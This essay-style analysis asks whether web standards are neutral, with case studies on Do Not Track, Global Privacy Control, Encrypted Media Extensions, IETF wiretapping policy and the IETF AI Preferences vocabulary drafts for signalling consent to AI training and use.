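The final text, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), allows three states. "DNT: 1" means that the user prefers not to be tracked, and "DNT: 0" means that the user prefers to allow it. If the user has made no choice, the preference is "unset" and the browser sends nothing. The standard leaves it to other documents and to the companies themselves to specify what a company must do when it receives a 1. A company can use a second mechanism in the standard to declare which set of rules it follows.

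Even so, the working group had to define tracking, and it settled on collecting data about a person across "contexts", where a context is everything one party controls. Companies with a common owner count as one party if users can easily discover the connection. So a large company could combine data from its own search engine, video site and mail service without tracking anyone, while an advertising firm that gathered the same amount of data from other people's sites would be tracking. This distinction is defensible because people usually know which company they are visiting, but it also favours companies that own many popular sites.

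The open dispute was over whether Do Not Track should be on by default. Microsoft announced in May 2012 that it would be in Internet Explorer 10. The company later moved the choice into the set-up of Windows 8, where users could accept a bundle of recommended settings that included the signal, or go through the settings individually. Roy Fielding, an Adobe employee who edited the standard and had helped to found the Apache web server, thought this broke the rule that the signal must reflect the user's choice. He wrote a patch for Apache that removed the Do Not Track header whenever it came from Internet Explorer 10. About 60 per cent of websites ran on Apache, according to The Register's *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting* (2012).

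"The only reason DNT exists is to express a non-default option," Fielding said, adding that the signal protects nobody unless its recipients believe a real person set it (IAPP, 2012). This was a serious concern because companies were free to ignore the header, and the main American advertising alliance had promised in February 2012 to honour it only where users had chosen it. If half the web's visitors sent the header without knowing it, advertisers would have an excuse to ignore everyone's.

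But the patch did not distinguish between people who had ignored the setting and people who had deliberately kept it, so it discarded real choices along with assumed ones. Many observers also thought Microsoft had followed the draft standard, according to MediaPost's *Can Apache's Do-Not-Track Killer Survive?* By 9 October 2012, a newer version of Apache contained code that cancelled the patch, according to MediaPost's *Apache Won't Override Do-Not-Track Headers* (2012).

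"Unset" looks like a neutral middle position between 1 and 0. In practice it worked much like a 0, because Fielding and Singer let companies interpret silence as they found appropriate unless a law told them otherwise. Like most defaults, this rule decided the matter for most users, and it decided it in the advertisers' favour. Microsoft's default would have decided it the other way, again without asking anybody. The standard did permit a third approach, in which the browser asks each person at first use. This would have cost users a few seconds and given advertisers the evidence of choice that Fielding wanted. (The drafters of the AI preference vocabulary also leave open what silence means.)

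The standard allows one exception to the "unset" default. If someone picks a browser with a name like "UltraPrivacyFred", that choice may count as a preference, and the browser can send a 1 from the start. Whether the same default is legitimate or an abuse therefore depends on how a company markets its browser.

The advertising alliance left the group in September 2013. By 2018 all the major browsers could send the header, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), but few of the companies receiving it acted on it. Jia (2019) announced the group's closure on 17 January 2019, citing a lack of adoption. Advertisers still did not comply after Microsoft stopped turning the header on by default in 2015, so it is hard to blame Microsoft. Because the designers stayed neutral about what recipients should do, tracking continued roughly as before, which suited the companies that tracked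 people.

### Global Privacy Control

In October 2020 a group of publishers, browser makers and privacy organisations announced a successor, the Global Privacy Control (GPC). The browser sends the header "Sec-GPC: 1", which has no 0 value. The important difference from its predecessor is that GPC has legal force in California. Residents there can tell a business not to sell their personal information or share it for targeted advertising, and state regulations require businesses to treat the signal as that request.

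California has enforced this. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay 1.2 million dollars to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. In September 2025 the state's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply 1.35 million dollars, partly for the same reason. About a dozen states now require businesses to honour such signals. Since January 2026 California has also required businesses to show visitors whether they have processed the request. From 1 January 2027, another California law, signed in October 2025, will require browser makers to offer a setting that sends such a signal. A standards body's approval turned out to matter much less than a regulator's, since California was enforcing the signal before the W3C had taken the specification into a working group.

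Defaults are still disputed, but officials now settle the question. Colorado's rules, for example, forbid a browser that comes with a device from sending the signal by default, but they treat installing a browser marketed for its privacy as a choice to send it. The compromise in Do Not Track was almost the same, except that companies can no longer decide for themselves whether to accept it.

GPC is not neutral in aim, since its designers wanted fewer companies to trade in personal data. It comes closer to neutrality of justification than one might expect, because an engineer can defend the meaning of the 1 by pointing to a statute, without having to defend the statute. That fits the situation Reagle described, in which a legitimate political process has set the policy and the technology carries it out. GPC also carries over the law's preferences. The signal has little effect on a company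 that uses data from its own services without selling or sharing it, so GPC, like Do Not Track, is less of a burden on companies with many services of their own.

### Encrypted Media Extensions

Film studios generally license their films to a streaming service only if it stops viewers from copying them. Until the early 2010s, services did this in the browser with plug-ins such as Adobe's Flash and Microsoft's Silverlight. In 2012, engineers from Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed a replacement, Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which led to one of the most bitter disputes in the W3C's history.

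EME is an interface between a web page and a piece of software in the browser called a content decryption module. When a browser loads an encrypted video, it alerts the page's script. The script selects a module, which generates a request for a key. The script passes the request to the streaming company's licence server and the reply back to the module, which decrypts the video. The W3C specified only the exchange between script and browser. A few companies, chiefly Google, Microsoft and Apple, make the modules and keep their workings secret.

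The EME specification could therefore state that it does not define a copy-protection system. It also required every browser to support Clear Key, a simple method that uses unhidden keys. This repeated the PICS argument, with an interface in place of a label format. But no studio would rely on Clear Key, so in practice the open interface was useful for commercial films only with a closed module. In 2019 the developer Samuel Maddock reported that Google had taken four months to answer a request to use its module in a small open-source browser, and had then refused.

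The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, objected in 2013 and joined the W3C to fight the proposal from inside. Its main concern was section 1201 of the United States' Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which makes it unlawful to bypass a technical lock on copyrighted work. The law can apply even if the person who bypasses the lock copies nothing. A researcher who examined a module for security flaws might be sued, and so might someone who altered a video player to help colour-blind viewers. The law has exceptions for research, including a temporary one that the Library of Congress adopted in 2015, but researchers considered them narrow and uncertain.

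The EFF then offered to stop opposing the standard if W3C members signed a covenant not to use such laws against people who bypassed EME for lawful purposes. Companies could still sue anyone who infringed copyright or stole trade secrets. The idea came from the W3C's patent policy, which already asked members to give up some legal rights. Under that policy, companies that help write a standard promise not to charge others for the patents needed to use it. Opponents replied that the patent policy protects people who implement a standard, while the covenant would protect people who break one, and that pirates could pose as researchers. The members did not agree on a covenant, and the W3C went ahead without one.

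Tim Berners-Lee, who as director had the final decision, defended it in a February 2017 post, *On EME in HTML5*. He acknowledged many of copy protection's faults but argued that the W3C had no power to prevent it. If browsers could not play protected films, the studios would move viewers to plug-ins or separate apps, where companies can collect more information about viewers under less scrutiny. He said a browser can confine the decryption module and limit the information it gets. Captions and other aids for disabled viewers work through the browser's normal features, and people can still link to a film on the web. Berners-Lee wanted legislators to reform the copyright act, but did not think that holding back a web standard would make them do it.

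Events supported the claim that the W3C had little power over EME. Google, Microsoft and Apple had put EME in their browsers years before the W3C's final decision. Mozilla disliked copy protection but added EME to Firefox in 2015 because it expected users to leave for a browser that could play their films. EME was already a de facto standard, so a refusal by the W3C would probably have changed little except its name.

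This doesn't answer the EFF, because the two sides were comparing EME with different things. Berners-Lee compared it with plug-ins and apps, and by that comparison viewers gained. The EFF compared it with EME plus a covenant, which would have placed little burden on honest companies and made researchers safer. That alternative was available only if the large companies would have signed the covenant to get the W3C's approval rather than do without it. They already had working software, so the W3C had little leverage. Its leverage was probably greatest in 2013, when it agreed to work on copy protection and asked for nothing in return.

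On 6 July 2017 the W3C announced the decision to publish the standard. The EFF appealed, the first such appeal by W3C members. Well under half of the membership took part in the vote. Of the 185 members that did, 108 supported the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. The W3C published the standard on 18 September, and the EFF resigned the same day. In an open letter, its representative Cory Doctorow complained that the W3C had abandoned its usual search for consensus in favour of a bare majority.

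The W3C's process was partly neutral. It followed its rules, and the EFF and Netflix had one vote each. But the independent researchers who bore the legal risk had no vote unless they belonged to a member organisation. The effect was not neutral compared with adopting a covenant, because the members declined to protect the researchers so that others could still take legal action against them.

### The IETF on surveillance

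The IETF refused a similar request from governments. By 1999 engineers were moving telephone calls onto the internet. Many countries required telephone companies to build in a way for police to listen, so a working group asked whether its protocols should include one. The IETF discussed the question on a public mailing list called Raven and at a meeting in Washington that November. Participants in favour argued that governments would insist on interception anyway, and that a publicly reviewed design would be safer than one that manufacturers wrote in private.

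In May 2000, the IETF's leadership published RFC 2804, *IETF Policy on Wiretapping*, which said that the IETF would not consider requirements for wiretapping when it wrote its standards. The document gives two main reasons. Laws on interception vary from country to country, so an international body is the wrong place to build them into standards. A hidden way to listen also makes a protocol more complicated and therefore less secure, because someone other than the police may find it. RFC 2804 also says that anyone who designs a wiretapping mechanism should publish it so that others can look for flaws. Engineers from Cisco published theirs in 2004 as RFC 3924.

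One section explains that the IETF took no moral position because participants did not agree on whether wiretapping was evil or necessary, and because no protocol can detect whether an act is moral. The refusal therefore has a good claim to neutrality of justification. A police officer who believes in wiretaps can accept that a hidden means of interception makes calls less secure. The reasoning still requires a value judgment that the security of everyone's calls outweighs the usefulness of hearing a suspect's, but many people with opposing politics could make that judgment.

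The IETF's refusal was not neutral in effect, and acceptance would not have been either. A protocol without an interception feature favours people who want private conversations and makes more work for the police. The refusal made less difference than either side feared, because other bodies, notably the European standards institute ETSI, wrote interception standards and manufacturers built the equipment, so the telephone network got the feature anyway.

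In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency and its partners were collecting. The IETF reacted more strongly this time. In RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (2014), Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig state the IETF's consensus that mass collection is an attack and that protocol designers should work against it where they can. They stress that they use "attack" in a technical sense that implies nothing about motives. A spy agency, an advertiser and a criminal can all use the same techniques, and a protocol that stops one stops the others.

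That is a better argument for even-handedness than Lessig's opponents had, since here the designers really could not help one party without helping the rest. But it rests on the assumption that a message belongs to the people at either end, and that anyone else who reads it is an adversary. Most people would accept this for a private letter, but they disagree about it when the reader is an employer or a police force with a warrant.

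Banks soon tested this when version 1.3 of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, dropped an older method that let a server's owner decrypt recorded traffic with one stored key. In 2016 Andrew Kennedy, from an American financial trade association, asked the working group to keep the method because banks used it to look for fraud and faults inside their own data centres. A group of engineers proposed a workaround in 2017. Farrell and others objected that it amounted to wiretapping and cited RFC 2804. Supporters replied that a bank reading its own traffic is not wiretapping. Participants at a meeting in Prague were split, so the proposal lacked rough consensus and did not advance. ETSI published its own variant the next year. Network operators had a more general complaint. RFC 8404 (2018), by Kathleen Moriarty and Al Morton, lists the routine tasks, from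 finding faults to blocking spam, that widespread encryption makes harder.

Mark Nottingham wrote the broadest statement, RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users* (2020), for the Internet Architecture Board. Nottingham argues that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties, which is an openly non-neutral aim. He acknowledges that many IETF participants are most comfortable making what they regard as purely technical decisions, but argues that these decisions make some uses of the internet easier and others harder, whatever the engineers intend.

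The engineers who would rather not take positions have a reasonable case. Nobody elected them, they have no special knowledge of politics, and they come from countries whose laws conflict. If the IETF announces whose side it is on, governments may also take their business to less scrupulous bodies, as the banks did. For these reasons, some engineers are also wary of proposals to review protocols for their effects on human rights. Yet they had to answer the question about wiretapping, and either answer would have helped somebody.

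End users also have conflicting interests. In 2019 a British association of internet providers nominated Mozilla for its annual "internet villain" award because Firefox was going to encrypt the lookups that turn a site's name into an address. This encryption hides the sites a person visits from their provider, but it also defeats the filters that many British parents rely on to block pornography. The association withdrew the nomination after protests. Nottingham advises the IETF to minimise harm when users' needs conflict, and not to benefit users in one jurisdiction by harming those in another. This advice offers little help when the conflict is within one household, between a parent who wants the filter and a teenager who wants to avoid it.

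## What can a website tell an AI company, and what can it not say?

Websites that want to restrict AI companies mostly use robots.txt, whose format the IETF specified in RFC 9309. Each group of rules in the file begins with the name of a crawler, or with an asterisk for every crawler the file doesn't name, and lists the paths that the crawler may or may not fetch. When two rules apply to the same page, the crawler follows the one with the longer path. If the paths are equally long, it should follow the rule that allows access. Crawlers may fetch any page that matches no rule, and any page on a site without a robots.txt.

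Robots.txt cannot express what a company may do with a page after fetching it. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but not in training data has to allow or block each crawler by name. The Japanese site AI観測ラボ (2026), in *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？*, gives the example of OpenAI, which runs GPTBot to collect training data and OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's search. Blocking GPTBot and allowing OAI-SearchBot comes close to what the newspaper wants. But this fails with any company that uses one crawler for both purposes, and the newspaper has to keep adding names. OpenAI acknowledged in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* (2026) that operators had to maintain separate rules for every provider.

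The IETF chartered its AI Preferences working group in January 2025 to give websites a standard way to state how AI companies may use their content. The group is writing one draft that defines a vocabulary for these statements and another that explains how to attach them to content, either in robots.txt or in a header that the server sends with each page. The design separates fetching from use, so a site can let a crawler fetch its pages and still object to their use in training.

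### The vocabulary in draft 08

Draft 08 of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) dates from September 2026 and was still the latest version at the end of November. Its editors are Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank that works on access to knowledge, and Martin Thomson of Mozilla. They warn in capital letters that its contents do not reflect the working group's consensus, "either in whole or part".

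The draft has three categories of use. A declaring party can allow or disallow each category, or leave it out. The recipient then gives each category one of three values: "allowed", "disallowed" or "unknown". If there is no statement, every category is "unknown".

- AI Training, with the label "train-ai", means using content to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model, one that produces text, images or other synthetic content.
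- AI Use, with the label "ai-use", means giving content to a generative model as input, unless the user supplied that content directly. It covers a chatbot that looks up a news article to answer a question.
- Search, with the label "search", covers applications whose main purpose is to select content and send users to it. Results must link to the source, and any excerpts must help users judge whether it is relevant. Summaries do not count as search.

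A newspaper that writes "train-ai=n, search=y" has refused training and accepted search. Its preference about AI use is unknown.

Search takes precedence over the other two categories. Suppose a search company trains a language model on the newspaper's articles so that it can translate headlines in its results. The newspaper refused generative model training, but its permission for search includes any training that the search application needs. The company must use the resulting model only for search. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record participants' worry that search providers might train general models while claiming to improve search. The condition in draft 08 forbids that, but the newspaper has no practical way to check whether a company complies.

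A mistake in a statement of preferences can have the same effect as stating no preference. If the newspaper's web manager types "Train-AI=n", the capital letters make the whole line unreadable, and every preference in it becomes unknown. If the manager types "train-ai=N", only the preference about training is lost. Keller and Thomson do not treat a wrong value as an error that the recipient should report, so an owner who mistypes an objection may never find out.

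Recipients must also ignore any label they do not know. This is normal engineering practice, because otherwise one new word could stop older software from reading the rest of the line. But this rule disadvantages the first people who use a new category, since a company with older software will act as if they had never objected. Adding a category requires a new standards-track RFC, and the group has already spent almost two years on these three.

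### How the categories changed

| Version | Categories |
| --- | --- |
| Draft 02, July 2025 | Automated Processing, AI Training, Generative AI Training, AI Use, Search |
| Draft 03, September 2025 | Automated Processing, AI Training, Generative AI Training, Search |
| Zürich proposal, October 2025 | Foundation Model Production, AI Output, Search |
| Draft 07, August 2026 | AI Model Training, Search |
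| Draft 08, September 2026 | AI Training, AI Use, Search |

The vocabulary began as a proposal that Open Future developed while the European Union was putting its AI Act into practice. The working group adopted it in April 2025, after a three-day meeting in Brussels. Open Future reported in *IETF working group will further develop our proposal for an opt-out vocabulary* (2025) that participants at the meeting wanted a text less tied to European law and asked for categories covering search and inference, the stage at which a trained model answers requests.

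The early drafts nested their categories. The broadest, Automated Processing, closely followed the EU's legal definition of text and data mining and contained all the others. A narrower category inherited the preference for the broader one unless the declaring party stated otherwise. A publisher could therefore refuse all automated processing except search, and the refusal would also cover uses that had not been invented yet. The minutes of the *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (Rada, 2025) record the argument that publishers wanted to refuse everything and then allow only what they understood.

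The dispute over inference began in the summer. Publishers wanted to control it because they expected to earn money from AI systems that answer questions using their articles. Opponents replied that a category covering every use of content by a trained model would be far too broad. For instance, it might let a site object when a disabled reader used AI to make a page accessible. Following sites' preferences was meant to be voluntary, but opponents feared that legislators would later make it mandatory. On 8 August the chairs told the editors to remove the category because they saw no path to consensus.

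In *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025), Open Future accepted that the removal made sense for the time being, but said it largely matched what AI developers wanted. Many rights holders felt that "the damage has already been done" in training, but that they still had some leverage over inference. Open Future also predicted that publishers without a category for inference would refuse all automated processing instead, defeating the purpose of precise categories.

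The chairs issued a last call in September 2025 on draft 03, in which Keller and Thomson (2025) had kept the nested structure without AI Use. Eric Rescorla, the engineer who edited TLS 1.3, objected that the whole scheme depended on today's technology. He imagined a company that gathers the same pages as its rivals but trains on only a few of them and looks up the rest when a user asks a question. The result is the same for a website, because the company uses its content to generate new content, but the draft would not count most of this use as training. Nottingham (2025), in *Re: WG Last Call*, quoted the objections in full and opened an issue for each of the main ones.

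Rescorla also thought the broad categories would mislead people. A crawler has to process a page automatically just to find its links, so refusing Automated Processing would amount to blocking crawlers, which site owners could already do with robots.txt. He called AI Training "a trap for the unwary" because many owners would refuse it when they objected only to generative AI, and so exclude useful applications by accident. He wanted the group to distinguish steering a user to content from producing a substitute for it.

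The chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, wrote in the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) that AI is a technique and not a purpose, so objecting to AI is like objecting to the programming language Python. This is a good argument against a catch-all category. It is weaker against a category for training, and the chairs also called the training of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, a distinct purpose.

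At a meeting in Zürich that autumn, the group reorganized the vocabulary around what users see. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* reports that participants representing AI developers with their own search engines proposed the change. These companies did not want a website's signal to regulate their internal processing. One search provider's representatives confirmed that even a traditional page of links now depends on models trained on the indexed content, so permission for search came to include training. Publishers got a category called "AI Output", which covered summaries and chatbot answers. The participants could not agree whether to call the remaining category "search", so they used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder.

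The compromise lasted only a few weeks. According to the IETF's minutes of a November meeting in Montreal, one participant had read the definition of AI Output thirty times without understanding it. Others found it confusing that AI Output included Search, since most publishers want to allow Search but refuse AI Output, and Thomson agreed to separate them. Over the winter the editors removed many of the contentious terms. By March 2026 the chairs were aiming for a "Minimum Viable Product" (IETF, 2026), and draft 07 contained only training and search.

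Publishers kept asking for the missing AI Use category. Participants at the April meeting cited data showing that crawling for AI answers was replacing search traffic and that small publishers were losing visitors. They also complained of "Frankenstein recipes", in which a model combines several cooks' work and may credit the result to one of them. An opponent answered that controlling what people do with information after publication breaks the bargain the open web rests on. The group met again on 26 August, a week after draft 07 appeared, and the category returned in draft 08.

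The new version is narrower than the one from 2025, which covered input to any trained model. A blind reader who uploads a document to a program that describes it is now outside the category, because the reader supplied the document. But the group has not decided whether pasting a web address, as many readers would, counts as supplying the page directly. In November, Cooper (2026) reported in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the group had nearly settled its definition of training and provisionally agreed on most of its definition of search, but that AI use was still contentious. The group missed its original deadline of August 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2026 listed in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* history.

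If the vocabulary has only two categories, a publisher can keep its articles out of a model's parameters but has no standard way to object when a chatbot retrieves and summarises them. That suits companies that sell answers. Adding AI Use to the vocabulary lets the publisher object to both, but some readers may lose tools they rely on. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposed a signal that covers only training, and four large AI companies promised in October 2026 to support it.

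### A photographer and her platform disagree

A photographer wants AI developers to train on her pictures and attaches "train-ai=y" to each file. The platform that hosts them has put "train-ai=n" in its robots.txt. An AI company that reads both statements must combine them, and unless it has another way to settle the conflict, the more restrictive one applies, so her pictures are off limits for training.

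If the photographer had refused and the platform had agreed, the photographer's refusal would have prevailed. The rule applies equally to everyone who states a preference, but a refusal always overrides an agreement. The tie-break in robots.txt works the other way, in favour of access.

Keller and Thomson point out that a recipient often cannot tell who made a statement. A line in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server, and may represent the wishes of the platform, its users or both. A rule that put creators first would serve the photographer better, but somebody would have to verify who the creators are. Putting the most permissive statement first would be easy to apply, but would let a platform override its users' objections. The restrictive rule seems the best of the three, because a developer who is wrongly refused only goes without some pictures, while pictures used by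 mistake cannot easily be removed from a model. The rule still assumes that unwanted use is worse than unwanted exclusion, and people who want knowledge to circulate freely may disagree.

The rule also lets platforms sell exceptions to a refusal. Contracts can override a stated preference, so a platform whose terms of service let it license users' pictures can refuse everyone in robots.txt and then offer the same pictures to AI companies for a fee. A photographer who wanted to give hers away has no say in this. A participant in Montreal who ran a small site complained that somebody else was expressing preferences for the site without the participant knowing what they were.

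### Two companies read the same silence

A retired teacher who has never heard of preference signals writes a blog about local birds, so the blog's preference on AI training is "unknown". One AI company treats that as permission and trains on the blog, while another treats it as refusal and does not. Both have followed the draft, because Keller and Thomson take no position on what an application should assume when a preference is unknown.

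Rescorla asked what the difference between "unknown" and "allowed" was, since a company must eventually either use a page or not. He also found it strange to discuss defaults in a document that doesn't require anyone to respect preferences. At a meeting in March 2026, Thomson called his proposed change reasonable but not substantive and preferred to defer it, according to the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026).

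One reason to keep the third value is that silence has different consequences in different legal systems. A company can record that the teacher said nothing and then apply the law of the country where it operates. By leaving the default to the law, the editors avoid defending a contested view of what it should be, so the choice does well on neutrality of justification.

When a website states no preference and the standard sets no default, AI companies decide what the silence means, and they have more at stake than anyone else. A company that assumes permission gets more training data than a cautious competitor, so companies have a reason to assume it wherever the law lets them. Do Not Track's "unset" state worked the same way. Setting either default would favor one side. A default of refusal would protect owners who never state a preference, but it would also withhold most of the web from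 small developers and researchers, since few owners would ever change it.

### An objection with no category

Suppose someone puts holiday pictures on a personal site and doesn't want a security firm to train a face-recognition system on them. Under draft 08, writing "train-ai=n" would not express this, because AI Training covers only generative models. A face-recognition system is a classifier, which sorts its input into categories or gives it a score. Keller and Thomson exclude the training of any model that performs only such tasks, even if the model could also generate content. AI Use doesn't apply either, because the pictures are not input to a generative model. A preference about search wouldn't apply, because the firm isn't running a search engine that sends people to the site.

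In draft 03, the same three words would have covered the firm, because AI Training then included every kind of machine learning. Participants had reason to narrow it, since they did not want a general objection to AI to deprive spam filters, security tools and detectors of child sexual abuse material of training examples. When polled in April, the room nonetheless favoured a broad definition. Some participants feared a "bait-and-switch", in which a company trains a model for a purpose that sites cannot refuse and later uses it to generate content. Draft 07 returned to generative models, and draft 08 added the explicit exclusion.

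One section of draft 08 would partly address the bait-and-switch by requiring developers that respect training preferences to pass them on with the model, so that later users know what the sites refused. The group has not decided whether to keep the section.

The nested categories would have let the owner of the holiday pictures refuse all training, and let someone who objected only to image generators refuse training for those alone. The drawback was Rescorla's trap, in which people in a hurry would pick the broadest refusal. The present vocabulary prevents that mistake by removing that option, which protects the makers of intrusive classifiers as much as the makers of harmless ones. The owner can still block the firm's crawler with robots.txt if they know its name.

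The end of nesting also changed how preferences apply to future uses. Under draft 03, a site's earlier refusal of Automated Processing would have extended to any category the IETF added later, whereas under draft 08 every site's preference on a new category starts out as unknown. Slides that the IETF published for the Montreal meeting summarized the dispute over a top-level category with one argument for it, that it would cover unexpected uses, and one against it, that it would have unintended consequences.

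### Yes, if you pay me

An author might be willing to let AI companies train on her essays if they pay her or credit her by name, but the vocabulary only lets her say yes or no. She could try adding a condition, as in "train-ai=y;credit". The syntax permits extra parameters, but Keller and Thomson define no meaning for them and require recipients to ignore any they don't know, so a company would read her conditional yes as an unconditional one. Her only safe statement is "train-ai=n", which is the same statement someone who would refuse at any price would make.

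An AI company that wants an essayist's work can still offer her a contract, which would override her website's signal. Contracts work for a large newspaper with lawyers, but they are unlikely to help an essayist whose work makes up a tiny part of a training set, because negotiating with her would cost more than her essays are worth.

Several rival formats can express more, although not all of them help her. Content Signals, from the network company Cloudflare, adds a line to robots.txt with a yes or no for search, AI input and AI training. These categories are nearly the same as those in draft 08, as Open Future noticed at Zürich. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which a W3C community group developed with European law in mind, reserves the right to text and data mining as a whole and can link to a policy with contact details and licence terms. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), backed by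 a group of publishers and web companies, is a full machine-readable licence. A website can use it to ask for attribution, a subscription, or a payment each time a company crawls a page or uses it in an answer. CC signals, a proposal from the licensing organisation Creative Commons, would let people ask for credit, for a contribution to the creator or the wider commons, or for openness in the resulting model.

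The essayist would do best with RSL or CC signals, provided that AI companies read them. Each extra term makes a format harder to implement, and payment also requires somebody to count uses and collect the money. A yes or no is simple enough for any developer to support, which especially helps small ones. Keller and Thomson allow other formats to build their categories into larger systems, so a site could state a refusal in the IETF's vocabulary and its price in RSL. Companies that read only the IETF's vocabulary would still see a refusal, and the essayist would be no worse off than with "train-ai=n" alone.

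### Signals under European law

Preferences have their clearest legal effect in the European Union. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has made a machine-readable reservation. Article 3 separately lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of this. If a court accepts "train-ai=n" as a reservation, the signal will bind a company that trains a commercial chatbot but not a university that trains a similar model for research.

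Courts have already had to decide what counts as a valid reservation of rights. In October 2024 a court in Amsterdam rejected a publisher's reservation against a media-monitoring firm because the publisher's robots.txt excluded only certain named AI crawlers. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg after the non-profit used one of his pictures while compiling a dataset for training image models. The reservation he relied on was a sentence in the terms of the stock agency that displayed the picture. LAION won in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025, when the higher court found that software available in 2021 could not have read such a sentence reliably. A common vocabulary would have helped both claimants and shown the defendants what they could not use.

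Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European developers have signed. Signatories promise to follow robots.txt, any later version of it that the IETF shows to be workable, and other suitable machine-readable reservations. Most large developers could therefore be committed to obeying a format that its designers describe as voluntary.

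Opponents of AI Use had this code in mind when they warned that preferences would become law. Open Future replied that the relevant promise covers only the training of general-purpose models, so it would give no force to a refusal of AI Use. That is correct about the present code, but a later law could be broader. Companies may also go further than the law requires. A participant in June 2025 predicted that some firms would treat a broad refusal as a legal order and stop their users from doing things that copyright exceptions permit.

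The vocabulary no longer fits the European right very well, although Europe is where it would have the most legal force. Text and data mining covers nearly any automated analysis of content, including the training of a face-recognition classifier, and Article 4 lets rights holders reserve all of it. Draft 03 had a category roughly that broad, but the group has since made the text less European, and draft 08 has no such category. A European photographer who wants to use the full reservation therefore needs TDMRep or some other format. At the June 2025 meeting, one participant warned that European rights holders would turn to another vocabulary if this one lacked a category broadly equivalent to the EU's.

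### "Strictly neutral"

Participants in the April 2026 meeting tried to settle how to describe the vocabulary's relation to the law. The minutes record a shared sense that the document must stay "strictly neutral". It should not appear to grant a licence or imply that stating a preference takes away legal exceptions people already have.

Draft 08 comes close to saying that a preference is not a licence. In it, Keller and Thomson write that preferences are without prejudice to applicable law and that recipients can choose whether to follow them. But the draft no longer includes draft 03's explicit statement that preferences create neither rights nor prohibitions. An AI company facing a lawsuit could present a site's "train-ai=y" as evidence of permission. A court might not accept it, particularly if the site's owner did not hold the copyright, but the argument would have been harder to make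 under draft 03's wording.

Exceptions caused a longer dispute. Draft 03 listed priorities that could justify ignoring a preference, including research, preservation, education and accessibility. It gave examples, such as an archive that processes old web pages to make them easier to find. Supporters of the list said that libraries and universities avoid legal risk and would read a bare "no" as a prohibition, even where the law allows them to use the material. One participant in April wanted to turn the examples into formal exclusions from the vocabulary. The EFF was also concerned for such work, and *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026) defended automated access partly because it helps people preserve and analyse information online.

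Rescorla argued that a specification that doesn't require anyone to respect preferences doesn't need to explain when ignoring them is acceptable, and that readers would treat any reason missing from the list as less valid. In April a participant objected that granting exceptions resembles licensing and exceeds the group's charter. Others complained that a paragraph about how people had treated such signals in the past relied on American ideas like fair use. The editors removed the list. Draft 08 mentions copyright exceptions once, in its introduction, and leaves open what might justify following or ignoring a preference.

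Both versions satisfy the wish expressed at the April meeting if they are judged by their effect on legal rights. An archive in Europe that may mine pages under Article 3 has that right with or without the list. But neither version is neutral in its effect on behavior. With the list, a cautious archive is more likely to use its exception, and a less scrupulous company is more likely to call its product "research". Without the list, some archives will hold back from lawful work, and publishers will gain control that the law did not give them.

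The shorter text is easier to defend as neutral in its justification, because the editors need not defend any view of which purposes deserve an exception. It mainly disadvantages institutions without lawyers. A separate guide for libraries and disability organisations could reduce that disadvantage without changing the signal, and publishers would lose little if the guide described only existing rights. Whoever wrote it would still have to choose which countries' exceptions to describe, and the April meeting's attempt at a short history of the subject failed over the same choice.

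## Who decides what the signals for AI mean?

Anyone may join the AI Preferences group, so the photographer, the essayist and the retired teacher have the same right to object to a definition as an engineer from Google. But procedural neutrality also depends on how hard it is for people to get their objections taken seriously.

### What taking part costs

Joining the mailing list is free, but the group settled much of the vocabulary at meetings. In the year from April 2025, it met in Brussels, Zürich, Montreal and Toronto, among other places. According to the IETF's minutes, Nottingham told a session in March 2026 that the group made progress at its interim meetings, which it holds between the IETF's general meetings, but made little progress between meetings.

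People can attend remotely, and the IETF waives the remote fee for those who ask. Attending a general meeting in person costs several hundred dollars, plus a flight and a hotel. Time is a bigger barrier than money. An engineer whose employer cares about the outcome can follow the mailing list during working hours for two years, while an essayist would have to give up days of writing to argue about a definition that might change again next month.

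Remote attendance also depends on a good internet connection and fluent English. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites figures from 2024 showing that 27 per cent of people in low-income countries had internet access. The web pages of people in those countries can still end up in training sets.

### Who takes part

*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (2021), by Stephen McQuistin and colleagues, uses the IETF's own records to measure who writes its RFCs. North Americans made up about three quarters of authors in 2001 and less than half in 2020. Europe gained most of that share and Asia gained some, while Africa and South America still supplied very few authors. Over the same period, the share of authors who worked for the ten most common employers rose from about a quarter to about a third. A typical RFC took about 15 months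 from first draft to publication in 2001 and more than three years in 2020, so an author now needs an employer willing to support the work for longer. Authorship is an imperfect measure of influence, since a participant can block or reshape a text without being listed as an author.

Only about one in ten respondents to the IETF's participant surveys is a woman. The anthropologist Corinne Cath spent several years observing the IETF and interviewing participants, and argued in *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (2023) that its abrasive style of debate drives people away, especially women and newcomers. Interviews can't show how many people left for that reason, but they do show a barrier to participation that fee waivers don't remove.

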